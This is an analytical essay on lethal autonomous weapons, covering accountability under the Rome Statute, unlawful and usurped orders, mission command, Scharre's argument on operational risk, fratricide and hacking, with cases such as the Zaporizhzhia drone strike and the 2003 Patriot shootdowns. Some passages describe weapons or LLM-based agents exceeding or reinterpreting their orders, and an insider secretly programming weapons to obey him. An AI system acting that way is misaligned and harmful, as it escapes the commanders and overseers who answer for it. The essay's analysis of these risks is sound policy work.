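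The reasons based on the chain of command and the constitution would still count against a weapon that worked perfectly, but the one based on humanitarian law might not, since better testing could in principle supply the missing assurance. The ethical reason appeals to honour, dignity, humanity and the controlled use of force. The committee also predicts, without giving evidence, that asking machines to open fire could cause an identity crisis or a collapse of cohesion in the forces. The same worry would apply to the Phalanx gun, which has not had that effect on the US Navy.

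The claim that such weapons are unacceptable *even if they perform well* rests mostly on the chain of command and the French constitution. That constitution binds only France, but any government, elected or not, can accept that it must direct its own forces. This principle is therefore a good basis for an agreement between states, but a chain of command leading up to a dictator also satisfies it.

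### The 2019 guiding principle

The CCW's expert group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, which SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, included in its survey of that year's arms control. Under principle (d), states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapon within the convention's scope. They must do so in accordance with international law, including by operating these weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

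States could accept this easily because it neither defines "responsible" nor forbids any weapon. Article 36 (2019), a British group that works on weapons law, saw some use in affirming that accountability cannot pass to machines, but thought this should arguably go without saying. A group of European states later made a stronger proposal, that weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command are unlawful. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, supports that proposal. Because of the word "completely", the proposal does not cover weapons with a working off switch, which France's 2019 definition also left out.

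Neither text is a binding rule. In November 2026 the CCW's review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The instrument's drafters will have to decide what "responsible" means, and a good way to do so is to examine cases in which someone has control without responsibility, or the reverse.

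### A lawful order that the weapon does not carry out

Suppose an officer orders a munition to stay west of a river, but it changes its own limits, crosses the river and hits a clinic. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, offers two obvious ways to hold him criminally responsible, but neither fits this case. Under Article 30, as reprinted by the French defence ministry, a crime normally requires intent and knowledge. The officer must have meant to hit the clinic or been aware that this would happen in the ordinary course of events, and neither is true here.

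Article 28 is stricter with commanders. They are liable if they should have known that their forces were committing crimes, or were about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them investigated. But the article covers crimes by forces under their command, and a munition cannot have the intent that would make the strike a crime. If no subordinate committed a crime, the commander had none to prevent. Human Rights Watch (2019) warned that fully autonomous weapons would leave this kind of gap in individual criminal responsibility for war crimes.

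Others deny that the gap exists. Acheson reports that Brown, the British officer at the 2017 CCW session, said only a change in the law could create a gap, since responsibility lies with the commander. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Meaningful Human Command* that people make a series of decisions before any such weapon goes into action, so a chain of responsibility always exists. Cottier would trace responsibility for an unlawful strike to those who designed, built, programmed or deployed the weapon, and ultimately to the state that used it.

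Unpredictability does not necessarily excuse anyone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published incidents have made it foreseeable that AI agents, software that chooses and takes actions towards a goal, will exceed their instructions, so someone who deploys one cannot plead that its particular misstep was unforeseeable. Most of the authorities it cites concern negligence and other civil liability, which does not require intent. French criminal law also covers some carelessness. For certain lesser offences, the penal code reaches people who helped create a dangerous situation if they deliberately broke a safety rule or exposed others to a particularly serious risk they must have known about.

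These replies refute the claim that nobody would answer for the clinic. An investigator can nearly always find someone. But the officer would be answering for a correct decision about the river that the weapon then reversed. Punishing commanders makes sense partly because it improves their decisions, and it cannot improve a decision that the weapon made instead of the officer. He did, however, decide to launch a weapon that could rewrite its limits. If he knew that it could, he is to blame for launching it, as are the people who approved it for service. The accountability argument is therefore better as a reason not to field the weapon than as a prediction that courts will have nobody to try.

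Investigating an error is hard even when a weapon does not change its own rules. The French defence ministry's committee expects that if a Phalanx destroyed a non-hostile aircraft, investigators would have to ask who chose to use it in that environment, whether they knew the error was possible and whether anyone had documented the risk during design. The committee wants a map of everyone's responsibilities in advance, without predicting what a court might decide.

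### An unlawful order that the weapon carries out

"Responsible" command has to cover the lawfulness of the order as well as control over the weapon. Suppose a captain orders a munition to destroy a working field hospital, and it does. He directed the strike, could have stopped it and can stand trial for it. If "responsible" meant only that a human gives the orders and answers for them, this strike would wrongly count as responsible command.

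Human soldiers are a safeguard against unlawful orders because they can refuse to carry them out. French military rules, as set out by the French defence ministry, forbid superiors to give unlawful orders and subordinates to obey them. Under the French penal code, obeying a lawful authority is a defence unless the act was manifestly unlawful. The Rome Statute allows a narrower defence. The soldier must also have had a legal duty to obey and not have known that the order was unlawful, and an order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always counts as manifestly unlawful. The law thus relies on soldiers to disobey in some cases. Soldiers often obey anyway, but a captain who needs ten of them to carry out an unlawful order has to consider that some may refuse, which he would not have to do with a perfectly obedient weapon.

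Engineers could restore part of the safeguard with software that blocks certain attacks, such as any strike on a listed hospital. A weapon with this software would disobey a captain who ordered such a strike, but it would still be under responsible command, provided that the state set the limit through the same chain of command before the captain received the weapon, and that he knows about it. The captain never had the authority to attack hospitals. The block is also a fixed rule, so the weapon is not a rule-changing one, and it prevents an attack that a human ordered, whereas the French committee worries about weapons that start attacks nobody ordered.

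Blocking an attack can still lead to deaths. If a ship's defence system mistakes an incoming missile for an airliner and holds its fire, the ship may be lost. The software would also catch only those orders whose illegality shows in the data available to it. It can compare coordinates with a list, but it cannot easily judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military gain, which Cottier considers a matter of values that needs human judgement. It also cannot tell that the captain has lied about who is in a building. The safeguard would be worth having against the plainest crimes, but in other cases it would be a poor substitute for a conscientious soldier.

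### Orders from a usurper

A colonel who turns the army's autonomous drones on the presidential guard has control of the weapons but no right to give the order. A coup leader normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn the government. Autonomous weapons make his task easier by reducing the number of people he needs. If each of *n* people would cooperate with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them cooperate is *q* to the power *n*. When *q* is 0.9, the chance that nobody refuses is about half a per cent for a plan that needs 50 soldiers and 73 per cent for one that needs three operators. These figures are invented and exaggerate the effect, because real soldiers influence one another and a coup can survive some refusals. But a plan that needs fewer people still gives fewer of them the chance to refuse. Remotely piloted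 drones reduce the number less, since each one in action still needs a pilot.

An insider with access to the software might also secretly program the weapons in advance to obey him over their lawful commanders. The weapons could follow every order until he used that power, so officers would have no reason to suspect he had it. Weapons could therefore escape responsible command without changing their own rules.

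Stronger identity checks do not solve the problem. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

A better safeguard is to require more people to take part in the decision. The French defence ministry's committee lists confirming an order by two different means as one way to keep control of a weapon. A state could go further and require an official outside the unit to confirm any use of these weapons on national territory. This would restore one of the people who might refuse an order. It would also slow the weapons' use, and an enemy could disable the force by cutting off the official.

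No such procedure works against the person at the top. A president who cancels an election and sends armed drones against the protesters may have the codes, the confirmations and, for the moment, the office. Under the French principle of free disposal of the armed forces, the colonel is clearly in the wrong, since the forces were never his to dispose of. The president's case is much less clear, because whether he still holds lawful authority is a constitutional question that nobody can settle by programming a drone. A ban on rule-changing weapons would do little about either man, since weapons that obey exactly suit both of them best.

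### Human soldiers also disobey

Critics of the argument can point out that armies already rely on subordinates who ignore or misunderstand orders and occasionally mutiny. If these failures do not make human soldiers unacceptable, it is not obvious why they should rule out a machine, particularly one that disobeys less often.

The usual reply is that an army can punish a soldier. The prospect of a court martial deters some disobedience, and a trial gives victims and comrades an answer. Neither applies to a machine, and the French defence ministry's committee says that nobody can attribute responsibility to a thing. But punishment matters here mainly as a means of securing obedience, and machines offer other means. An army can ground a faulty weapon, correct its software and test the correction on every copy, which it cannot do with a disobedient soldier. If these measures worked reliably,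 having nobody to court-martial would matter much less for discipline, though it would still matter to victims' families.

A stronger reply is that officers know roughly how soldiers disobey, because they have long experience of fear, exhaustion and resentment and can see them coming in people they live with. They have no comparable experience of a machine that rewrites its own limits. A working paper of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) calls predictability and reliability essential for military command and control, and distinguishes between them. A weapon that departs from its orders once in a thousand missions may be more reliable than a platoon but still harder to command if nobody can predict how it will depart from them.

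### Delegation is normal

The harder objection is that good armies want subordinates to depart from the letter of their orders. Mission command, a practice that goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, is now NATO's overall philosophy of command. The commander states the operation's purpose, limits and desired result, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this practice to machines. They think "meaningful human control", the usual phrase in the debate, implies a kind of micromanagement that jamming can make impossible and that wastes the machine's speed. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which the machine acts on its own within the bounds of a human commander's intent.

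Much of this is compatible with the French position. The French defence ministry's committee accepts that commanders may leave decisions to lower levels, and it defines delegation as assigning "a clearly determined part" of one's authority. A commander could have authorised the munition in the valley to follow a launcher up to two kilometres past the ridge if no friendly troops were there. Crossing the ridge would then be part of the order, and no rule would change. Such conditional orders capture many of the benefits of initiative, but they cannot cover situations the commander did not foresee.

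Hepworth and colleagues describe such a situation, in which an imaginary robotic vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. Its commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells it to put concealment before speed. If a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify him and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway round, and approves. Hepworth and colleagues regard this as mission command working as it should, since the commander's intent was to save the soldier's life.

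This seems reasonable for an ambulance, but in a weapon it would breach the French committee's rule that the chain of command must explicitly approve any new framework. Approval halfway through would come too late for anyone the weapon had already hit. The story also depends on the commander having stated his actual reasons. If he had set the 5 per cent limit because his artillery would shell the area soon afterwards, and had not thought to say so, the vehicle would have carried the casualty into friendly fire while correctly following the intent it was given. A human driver might have heard about the barrage, or asked why the limit was there.

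Hepworth and colleagues concede much of this reply from shared understanding. Drawing on earlier work, they compare command principles with what machines can do and find that mutual trust does not carry over at all, while shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative carry over only in part. In place of trust, they rely on the commander's confidence in a machine that the army has trained, evaluated and certified for the task. That may be enough when a mistake means a late ambulance, but when it means an unauthorised attack, the principles that carry over only in part matter most.

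More capable software might close the gap in understanding, but it could also make delegation harder to limit. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In her example, an agent ordered to maintain air superiority over a sector would set its own intermediate goals and reorder them as new radar tracks appeared, without waiting for a human. Davidovic argues that moving initiative and interpretation into the software leaves human judgement ineffectual in that part of the process, even if a person gave the original order. She is writing mainly about software that combines intelligence and manages battles, but her point also raises a problem for the French definition. If the order is in plain language, a weapon can change its mission by interpreting the words differently, without any change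 to the written rules or the wording of the order.

Human lieutenants also misinterpret orders, but their mistakes usually affect fewer forces and are easier to catch. When a lieutenant misreads an order, perhaps thirty soldiers go the wrong way, and the lieutenant on the next hill, who has probably read it correctly, may radio to ask what they are doing. A thousand weapons with the same software are likely to misinterpret the order in the same way, and none would detect the others' error. A commander who delegates to machines therefore has to provide a second reading, for instance by keeping a human officer over each small group of weapons, with a working link and time to use it. This would bring back some of the personnel that autonomous weapons allow a commander to do without.

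## Operational risk without a human operator

A thousand autonomous weapons that make the same mistake are dangerous even when everyone agrees who commands them. Scharre built an argument on this danger in 2016, setting aside law and morality to ask only whether armed forces could use such weapons safely. He granted that the weapon works under most conditions and that commanders can use it lawfully in at least some places, such as under the sea, where there are no civilians.

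He argues that engineers cannot test a complex system in every condition it will meet, and that enemies will try to make it fail. If it fails and no operator can intervene, it continues to do harm until it runs out of ammunition or fuel. Other weapons with the same software have the same fault and may fail at the same time. Even a rare fault could therefore lead to "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack the forces that launched them.

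Scharre accepts that machines may make fewer mistakes than people. The dispute is over how much harm a mistake causes, and whether a small chance of an enormous failure should count for more than a steady number of small ones.

### Damage potential

Damage potential is the harm a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it or it stops. It depends on the weapon's armament and targets, how long the failure lasts, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and one that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only radars. Scharre says an army must also add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in use at the time, since they may all fail together.

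A simple formula, which is not Scharre's, connects several of these factors. Suppose *N* identical weapons each carry *m* missiles and fire *r* missiles a minute, all at wrong targets, and operators need *t* minutes to notice and stop them. The weapons will fire *N* × *r* × *t* missiles in error, up to a maximum of *N* × *m*. Operators can reduce this number by stopping the weapons sooner, but not if the weapons fire all their missiles within seconds. Giving each weapon fewer missiles lowers the maximum whether or not an operator is watching.

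Scharre illustrates the point with four weapons that hunt radars. Two are real, the HARM missile and the Harpy munition, and two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. He supposes that all four have the same seeker and the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What a human decides | Wrong targets one weapon can hit | How the harm ends |
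|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | To attack one known or likely radar | One | The missile flies for under five minutes, and the crew can stop firing |
| Harpy | To attack radars somewhere in a wide area | One | The crew can stop launching, but may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Drone that asks for approval | Whether to attack each target it reports | Probably one or two | The operator refuses further attacks |
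| Fully autonomous drone | To send it into an area | As many as it has missiles | It runs out of missiles or fuel, perhaps after 8 to 24 hours |

Every weapon in the table has an equally bad seeker. The Harpy is riskier than the HARM because it searches for longer over a wider area, which gives it more chances to encounter something it should not attack. The fully autonomous drone is riskier still because it can repeat the error.

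Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons have an inherently higher damage potential than equivalent weapons under human control. But a crewed bomber that drops its whole load on the wrong town after a human has approved the strike does far more harm than a stray Harpy. His analysis therefore gives no reason to treat all autonomous weapons alike, and some reason to worry about a weapon's ammunition and fuel capacity as much as its autonomy.

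### Accidents that testing misses

Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of computer code. Rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA got the space shuttle's code down to zero errors, but this took teams of engineers, and the code was only about 500,000 lines long.

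Most of those errors may be harmless by themselves, but combinations are harder to deal with. If a weapon's behaviour depends on just 40 conditions, each present or absent, such as rain or a second radar nearby, they can combine in about 1.1 trillion ways. Testing them all at a thousand a second would take 35 years. Engineers therefore test a sample, which may not include the combination that matters. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Everybody knew about the date line, but testing had not shown what the software would do there. All eight aircraft had the same flaw, so flying together gave them no protection.

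Colijn and Podar (2025) also warn in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that even rigorously tested weapons may behave unpredictably and harmfully in real conditions. The case against these weapons depends heavily on how often this would happen, which the warning does not specify.

Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody anticipated. In a tightly coupled one, one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Perrow argued that serious accidents in systems with both properties are bound to happen eventually, however hard the staff try to prevent them.

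His standard example is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through because someone had left a valve closed. A repair tag hid the light that showed the valve's position. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

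Each fault at Three Mile Island was minor and preventable, and no test of a single part would have revealed their combined effect. But the accident is an awkward example for anyone who thinks a human operator would prevent such failures. The plant had operators on duty, and some of their actions were wrong because they could not tell what was happening. Scharre answers that a person who approves each shot supplies the slack that the reactor lacked, because one wrong shot cannot lead to the next until somebody agrees to it.

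Perrow's claim that accidents are "inevitable" is also weaker than it sounds. Any accident with a fixed chance above zero becomes nearly certain given enough opportunities, so what matters is how long that takes. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then started SUBSAFE, a programme covering design, materials, manufacture and testing, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that all the armed forces that might buy autonomous weapons could match this discipline, and he notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have a far worse record. He is probably right, especially about cheap weapons that an army builds by the thousand and expects to lose. Still, the US record shows that "inevitable" accidents can be decades apart. The argument for a ban has to rest on how bad an accident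 would be and how poorly anyone can estimate its likelihood.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

Soldiers' mistakes tend to differ, while copies of one program share theirs. An invented example shows how much this can matter.

An army sends out 100 drones with four missiles each, which makes 400 shots. If a person authorises every shot and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, each independently of the rest, the expected number of wrong shots is 400 × 0.02 = 8. The standard deviation, the usual spread around that figure, is the square root of 400 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 2.8, so the army can count on a result fairly close to 8. More than 20 wrong shots would occur less than once in 10,000 such operations.

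Now suppose the drones fire without authorisation. Their software normally makes no mistakes, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a shared fault makes all 400 shots wrong. The expected number of wrong shots is 0.01 × 400 = 4, half the human figure. But 99 operations in 100 produce no wrong shots, and the other produces 400.

A supervisor might limit the damage. If he notices the fault and halts the whole fleet after each drone has fired once, the worst case falls to 100 wrong shots and the expected number to 1.

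| Arrangement | Expected wrong shots | Result on a 1-in-100 bad day | Average of the squared number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human authorises each shot | 8 | About 15 | 72 |
| No human can intervene | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| A supervisor halts the fleet after one shot each | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Human authorisation does worst on average harm but best, by a wide margin, on a bad day. Averages are a good guide if every wrong shot does about the same harm, but an army that can replace eight vehicles may not survive the loss of 400 in an afternoon. The last column assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of wrong shots, so that ten are a hundred times as bad as one. Under that assumption, human authorisation does best and unsupervised drones do far worse than either alternative. Other assumptions are possible, and a commander who expects to lose the war anyway might reasonably care more about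 the average.

The 1 per cent risk is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody would know the real figure. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that estimates within NASA of the risk of a fatal failure ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. If the invented fleet's risk is above 2 per cent, the unsupervised drones do worse on average than drones that need human authorisation. If it is 1 in 10,000, the expected number falls to 0.04, but the worst case is still 400.

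A risk that sounds negligible can also recur many times. Scharre imagines a weapon that tests have confirmed has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide, which a minister might well accept. If that is the chance at each encounter with friendly forces, two million encounters would produce 200 fratricides. That many encounters is plausible, since America's Patriot air-defence batteries had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

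The example favours human operators by treating their errors as independent. Operators who look at the same faulty display may all approve the same kind of wrong target, particularly if they have come to trust the machine. Requiring their authorisation would then do little to prevent the first wrong shots, but they could still stop once reports of friendly losses came in. Scharre mainly emphasises this ability to stop, arguing that humans can usually keep a failure from spreading even though they cannot be relied on to prevent it.

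### An enemy looking for the fault

Unlike a nuclear plant, where everyone on staff wants safe operation, a weapon has opponents who may deceive its sensors, corrupt the data its software relies on or take control of it. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* notes that camouflage, deception and electronic warfare can distort what an AI system observes, and that systems which keep learning in the field face a further danger.

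The 1 per cent in the example is misleading when the weapon faces an enemy. A tester who tries a million ordinary situations may never find the one that causes the failure, but an enemy who discovers it can create it on purpose. He can also save it for the moment when it will do the most damage, whereas a random fault is as likely in a quiet week as during an offensive. Failure rates from peacetime testing are therefore likely to be too optimistic for war, and nobody can say by how much.

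An enemy gains more from studying a captured weapon when others run identical software, because whatever it learns applies to them too. On 6 July 2026, Russia launched about six small drones at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on an investigation by the New York Times, investigators found unencrypted minicomputers inside two of them. Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images that the drones used for navigation and the code that specified what to attack. Encryption would have made this harder, but an army that uses up drones in large numbers must expect the enemy to study the remains.

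People can be tricked too, but a soldier who hears a radio order to fire on his own base will probably suspect that the enemy sent it. Scharre counts this common sense as a natural defence against hacking, which a weapon lacks unless its engineers anticipated the trick. He expects that a fully autonomous weapon would be a particularly attractive target for hackers, because nobody could regain control of it once they had turned it against its own side.

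Opposing machines may also cause a disaster that neither side planned. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Investigators still dispute the cause, but automated trading programs at least made the fall worse. American regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that suspend trading when prices drop too fast. Scharre points out that two armies have no regulator to suspend the fighting, so each has to build its own circuit breakers.

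### The off switch

The obvious safeguard is a human supervisor who can shut the weapon off. Supervising a distant drone requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam or abuse, so designers have to decide what the drone should do when the link fails. Scharre describes three designs. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a human has already approved and does not use lethal force even to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" drone may also defend itself with limited force. A "fail-deadly" drone goes further and attacks new targets that it selects itself.

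Jamming makes a fail-safe drone harmless if nobody has yet approved a target, but it turns a fail-deadly drone into a fully autonomous weapon. In effect, the enemy can decide when human supervision of a fail-deadly drone ends.

An army could also leave out the link altogether. This would make a takeover less likely by denying hackers one way in, but Scharre thinks it would be "a strange choice". Malicious software could still reach the weapon during maintenance, and the army would have no way to stop a weapon that went wrong, so a takeover would do more harm.

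Whether he is right depends on how secure the link is. In the invented fleet, supervision reduces the expected number of wrong shots from 4 to 1. Suppose the link also gives an enemy some extra chance, *h*, of seizing the whole fleet, locking out the supervisor and misdirecting all 400 shots. The expected number is then roughly 1 + 400*h*, which is below 4 only if *h* is less than 0.75 per cent. If *h* is higher than that, the army should expect fewer wrong shots without the link. Even with a more secure link, the worst case returns to 400 wrong shots.

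Engineers can make the dilemma less severe by limiting the link to an order to stop. An enemy who captures the link can then disarm the drones but cannot send them against their owners, although the owners could still lose a battle without them. Crews of defensive guns on ships have an easier task, because they sit close to the weapon, control it by cable and can disable it by hand.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". Since then, designers have made the choice he thought strange and left out the link to an operator. The drones at Zaporizhzhia carried cameras but no antenna for contacting an operator. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that versions of the V2U, a Russian drone that can select targets by itself, recovered in late 2025 also lacked external communications systems. The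 designers were probably more concerned about jamming than hacking.

At Zaporizhzhia, operators had sent the drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One drone's software then picked its aim point, most likely the propane tanks, and nobody could call the drone off. It missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians. Accounts differ on how autonomous the drone was. Salon considers its targeting less comprehensive than the V2U's, because humans had selected the petrol station, while Hindustan Times emphasises that they had not designated a target within the area.

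A link might not have saved the three, since a miss leaves very little time, but sometimes a few seconds are enough. Scharre retells an episode from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, an American crew was steering a bomb by camera towards a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field.

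None of these reports describes a fleet of drones attacking its own side, so mass fratricide by autonomous weapons is still a prediction. Salon thinks that only a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides have used had autonomous functions. But Salon considers it plausible that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones will be operating within a few years, in which case a fleet of 100 would not be unusual.

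### Whether the risk is low

In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for the American research organisation CNA, Lewis (2018) judged the real risk of civilian casualties and fratricide to be low. This judgement applies only to four fears that Lewis found to be common: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they offend the public conscience, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. It does not contradict Scharre's argument, which depends on none of these fears because it starts from a lawful weapon that usually identifies its targets correctly.

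Lewis compares the public debate to BP, which told its staff to put lids on their coffee cups but suffered the Deepwater Horizon explosion three years after its new chief executive had made safety his priority. He then sets out the risks he thinks armed forces neglect, including lost communications, the lack of a human operator to override the machine, and test methods that do not suit software whose behaviour engineers cannot fully predict. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a two-page CNA summary, adds overconfidence among operators. Lewis describes unintended attacks, including fratricide, as a serious and immediate risk, so his report is only partly an argument against Scharre.

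The two differ about the remedy. Lewis holds that human control covers much more than the decision to fire, because commanders also plan operations, write rules of engagement and train their forces. He points to Afghanistan, where the NATO-led force caused fewer civilian casualties after it changed how it prepared operations. For example, it studied daily life in an area and placed snipers in advance, which left soldiers fewer decisions to make under fire. Commanders could make similar adjustments for machines.

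This is good advice, but it applies only partly to autonomous weapons. Planning gives a weapon fewer opportunities to go wrong, but it can't stop one that has already started to. The force in Afghanistan also had time for analysts to study several hundred separate incidents, find the common causes and recommend changes. A fault shared by many autonomous weapons could cause several hundred incidents before analysts began to study them.

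Lewis also points out that people are poor at this work. Misidentification by humans is a significant cause of civilian deaths, and he thinks AI could reduce it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, opens his case for human judgement with his own Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight. Tired, frightened soldiers will probably be wrong more than 2 per cent of the time. If they are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the human-authorised fleet fires 40 wrong shots on average, ten times as many as the unsupervised one. At some level of human error, requiring human authorisation leads to too many deaths to be worth the protection it gives against catastrophe. Scharre does not say where that level is, and it must vary with the weapon and the battle.

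### Limits set before launch

An army can also limit the size of a catastrophe without an operator. If it sends the 100 drones in waves of ten and checks what each wave did before launching the next, a shared fault can misdirect at most 40 shots, compared with 100 under the supervisor. There is also no radio link to jam or capture. But the army gives up the mass attack, which may have been its reason for sending 100 drones.

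It could instead install two independently written programs, each in half the fleet. A single fault would then affect no more than 200 shots. A fault in one program or the other would be about twice as likely, so the expected number of affected shots would stay at 4, but the worst plausible day would be half as bad. This works only if the programs fail independently. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the earthquake that cut off the grid also caused the tsunami that flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. Two programs whose engineers relied on the same pictures of enemy vehicles could likewise fail together.

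Geographic limits are already in use. The Swedish drone in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) relied on a human-drawn map. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) recounts an attack near Bakhmut in about 2024, in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes the drones, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". As the manufacturer, he may be exaggerating. If he is right, the safety of Ukraine's own soldiers depended entirely on the map being correct and on none of them straying into the area.

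Physical limits on a weapon are firmer than limits set in software. A fault or intruder that corrupts a weapon's targeting may also corrupt the software that keeps it within a boundary on a map. A small fuel tank, a rack with room for only one missile, and a mechanical timer that cuts the power all limit the harm whatever happens to the software.

Limits of this kind address much of Scharre's argument for small munitions but less of it for large drones, because armies want those drones for their range, endurance and ammunition.

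### What the argument excludes and what it restricts

Scharre recommends teams of humans and machines "whenever possible" but does not call for a ban. In these teams, software tracks and aims while a person judges whether to attack and can stop the weapon. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, works this way. It automatically marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and an operator then confirms each target.

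Jamming makes such teams harder to run but rarely impossible. Scharre suggests that crews in nearby aircraft could approve targets over short-range links that resist jamming and carry little data. The war in Ukraine has produced a cheaper solution, in which an operator chooses the target and software guides the drone through the last seconds if jamming cuts the link. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone hit what was probably a Russian tank in this way, according to Salon. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. These drones need a link only until the operator has chosen the target, which weakens the claim that jamming forces armies into full autonomy. A force would still need full autonomy to attack targets that appear after the link is lost.

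Time is a harder limit on teamwork. Scharre's model was chess, where a human with a computer could then beat either alone. He conceded that the human adds nothing in games that allow 30 to 60 seconds and may even introduce errors. He expected that interval to grow as computers improved. The number of shots is also a problem. If each approval takes 30 seconds, one operator would need three hours and 20 minutes to authorise the fleet's 400 shots, and ten operators would need 20 minutes. Under such pressure, operators may start to approve everything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that combat can make nominal human control "more theoretical than real".

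The argument is strongest against a fully autonomous drone that carries many missiles, has a long range and is built in many identical copies, if an army wants it for attack and a person could have chosen its targets. It supports restricting, but not banning, a munition like the Harpy or a ship's defensive gun. The Harpy has a single warhead, so commanders can limit the harm by limiting how many they launch and where. With the gun, incoming missiles may leave no better option, and the crew can reach the weapon. The argument supports no limits on the HARM, an anti-radiation missile. Scharre would also consider letting a drone that has lost its communications link defend itself with limited force.

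Scharre's conclusion is conditional even for the large drone. He holds that the military need would have to be "quite high" to justify the risk, and he accepts that a state fighting for its existence might logically take it. This standard is demanding, but each government would judge for itself whether it had met it.

Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Predictability is a different criterion from potential damage. A drone model that behaves well in every trial could pass a test of predictability and still be capable of enormous damage if an army buys five thousand, while a small experimental munition might fail the test even though it could do little harm.

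A weapon that can change its own rules may not keep to its limits on area, targets and time, so only its ammunition and fuel cap the harm it can do. That is a nearly decisive objection to a large drone of this kind. But a rule-changing munition with one small warhead and ten minutes of fuel could do less damage than a Harpy, and an army could accept it if operational risk were the only concern.

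## The record of automated weapons in service

Armed forces have used automated air defences for decades, so we can test the argument from operational risk against real weapons as well as hypothetical ones. These systems detect and classify objects and help crews shoot them down, and they have sometimes contributed to crews shooting down their own side's aircraft. In the best-documented cases, a person decided to fire, and no weapon's mission was selected automatically. We can therefore learn from the record how people and automation fail together, but much less about weapons that no one can stop.

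### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American missile system that ground crews use against aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to intercept ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's performance a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and stopped eight and probably the ninth. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

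The first was a British Tornado. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, it was returning to its base in Kuwait as the second of a pair and had just begun to descend. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew of the Patriot battery below were watching for ballistic missiles when their system began to track the Tornado. Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew, and the descending aircraft met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them.

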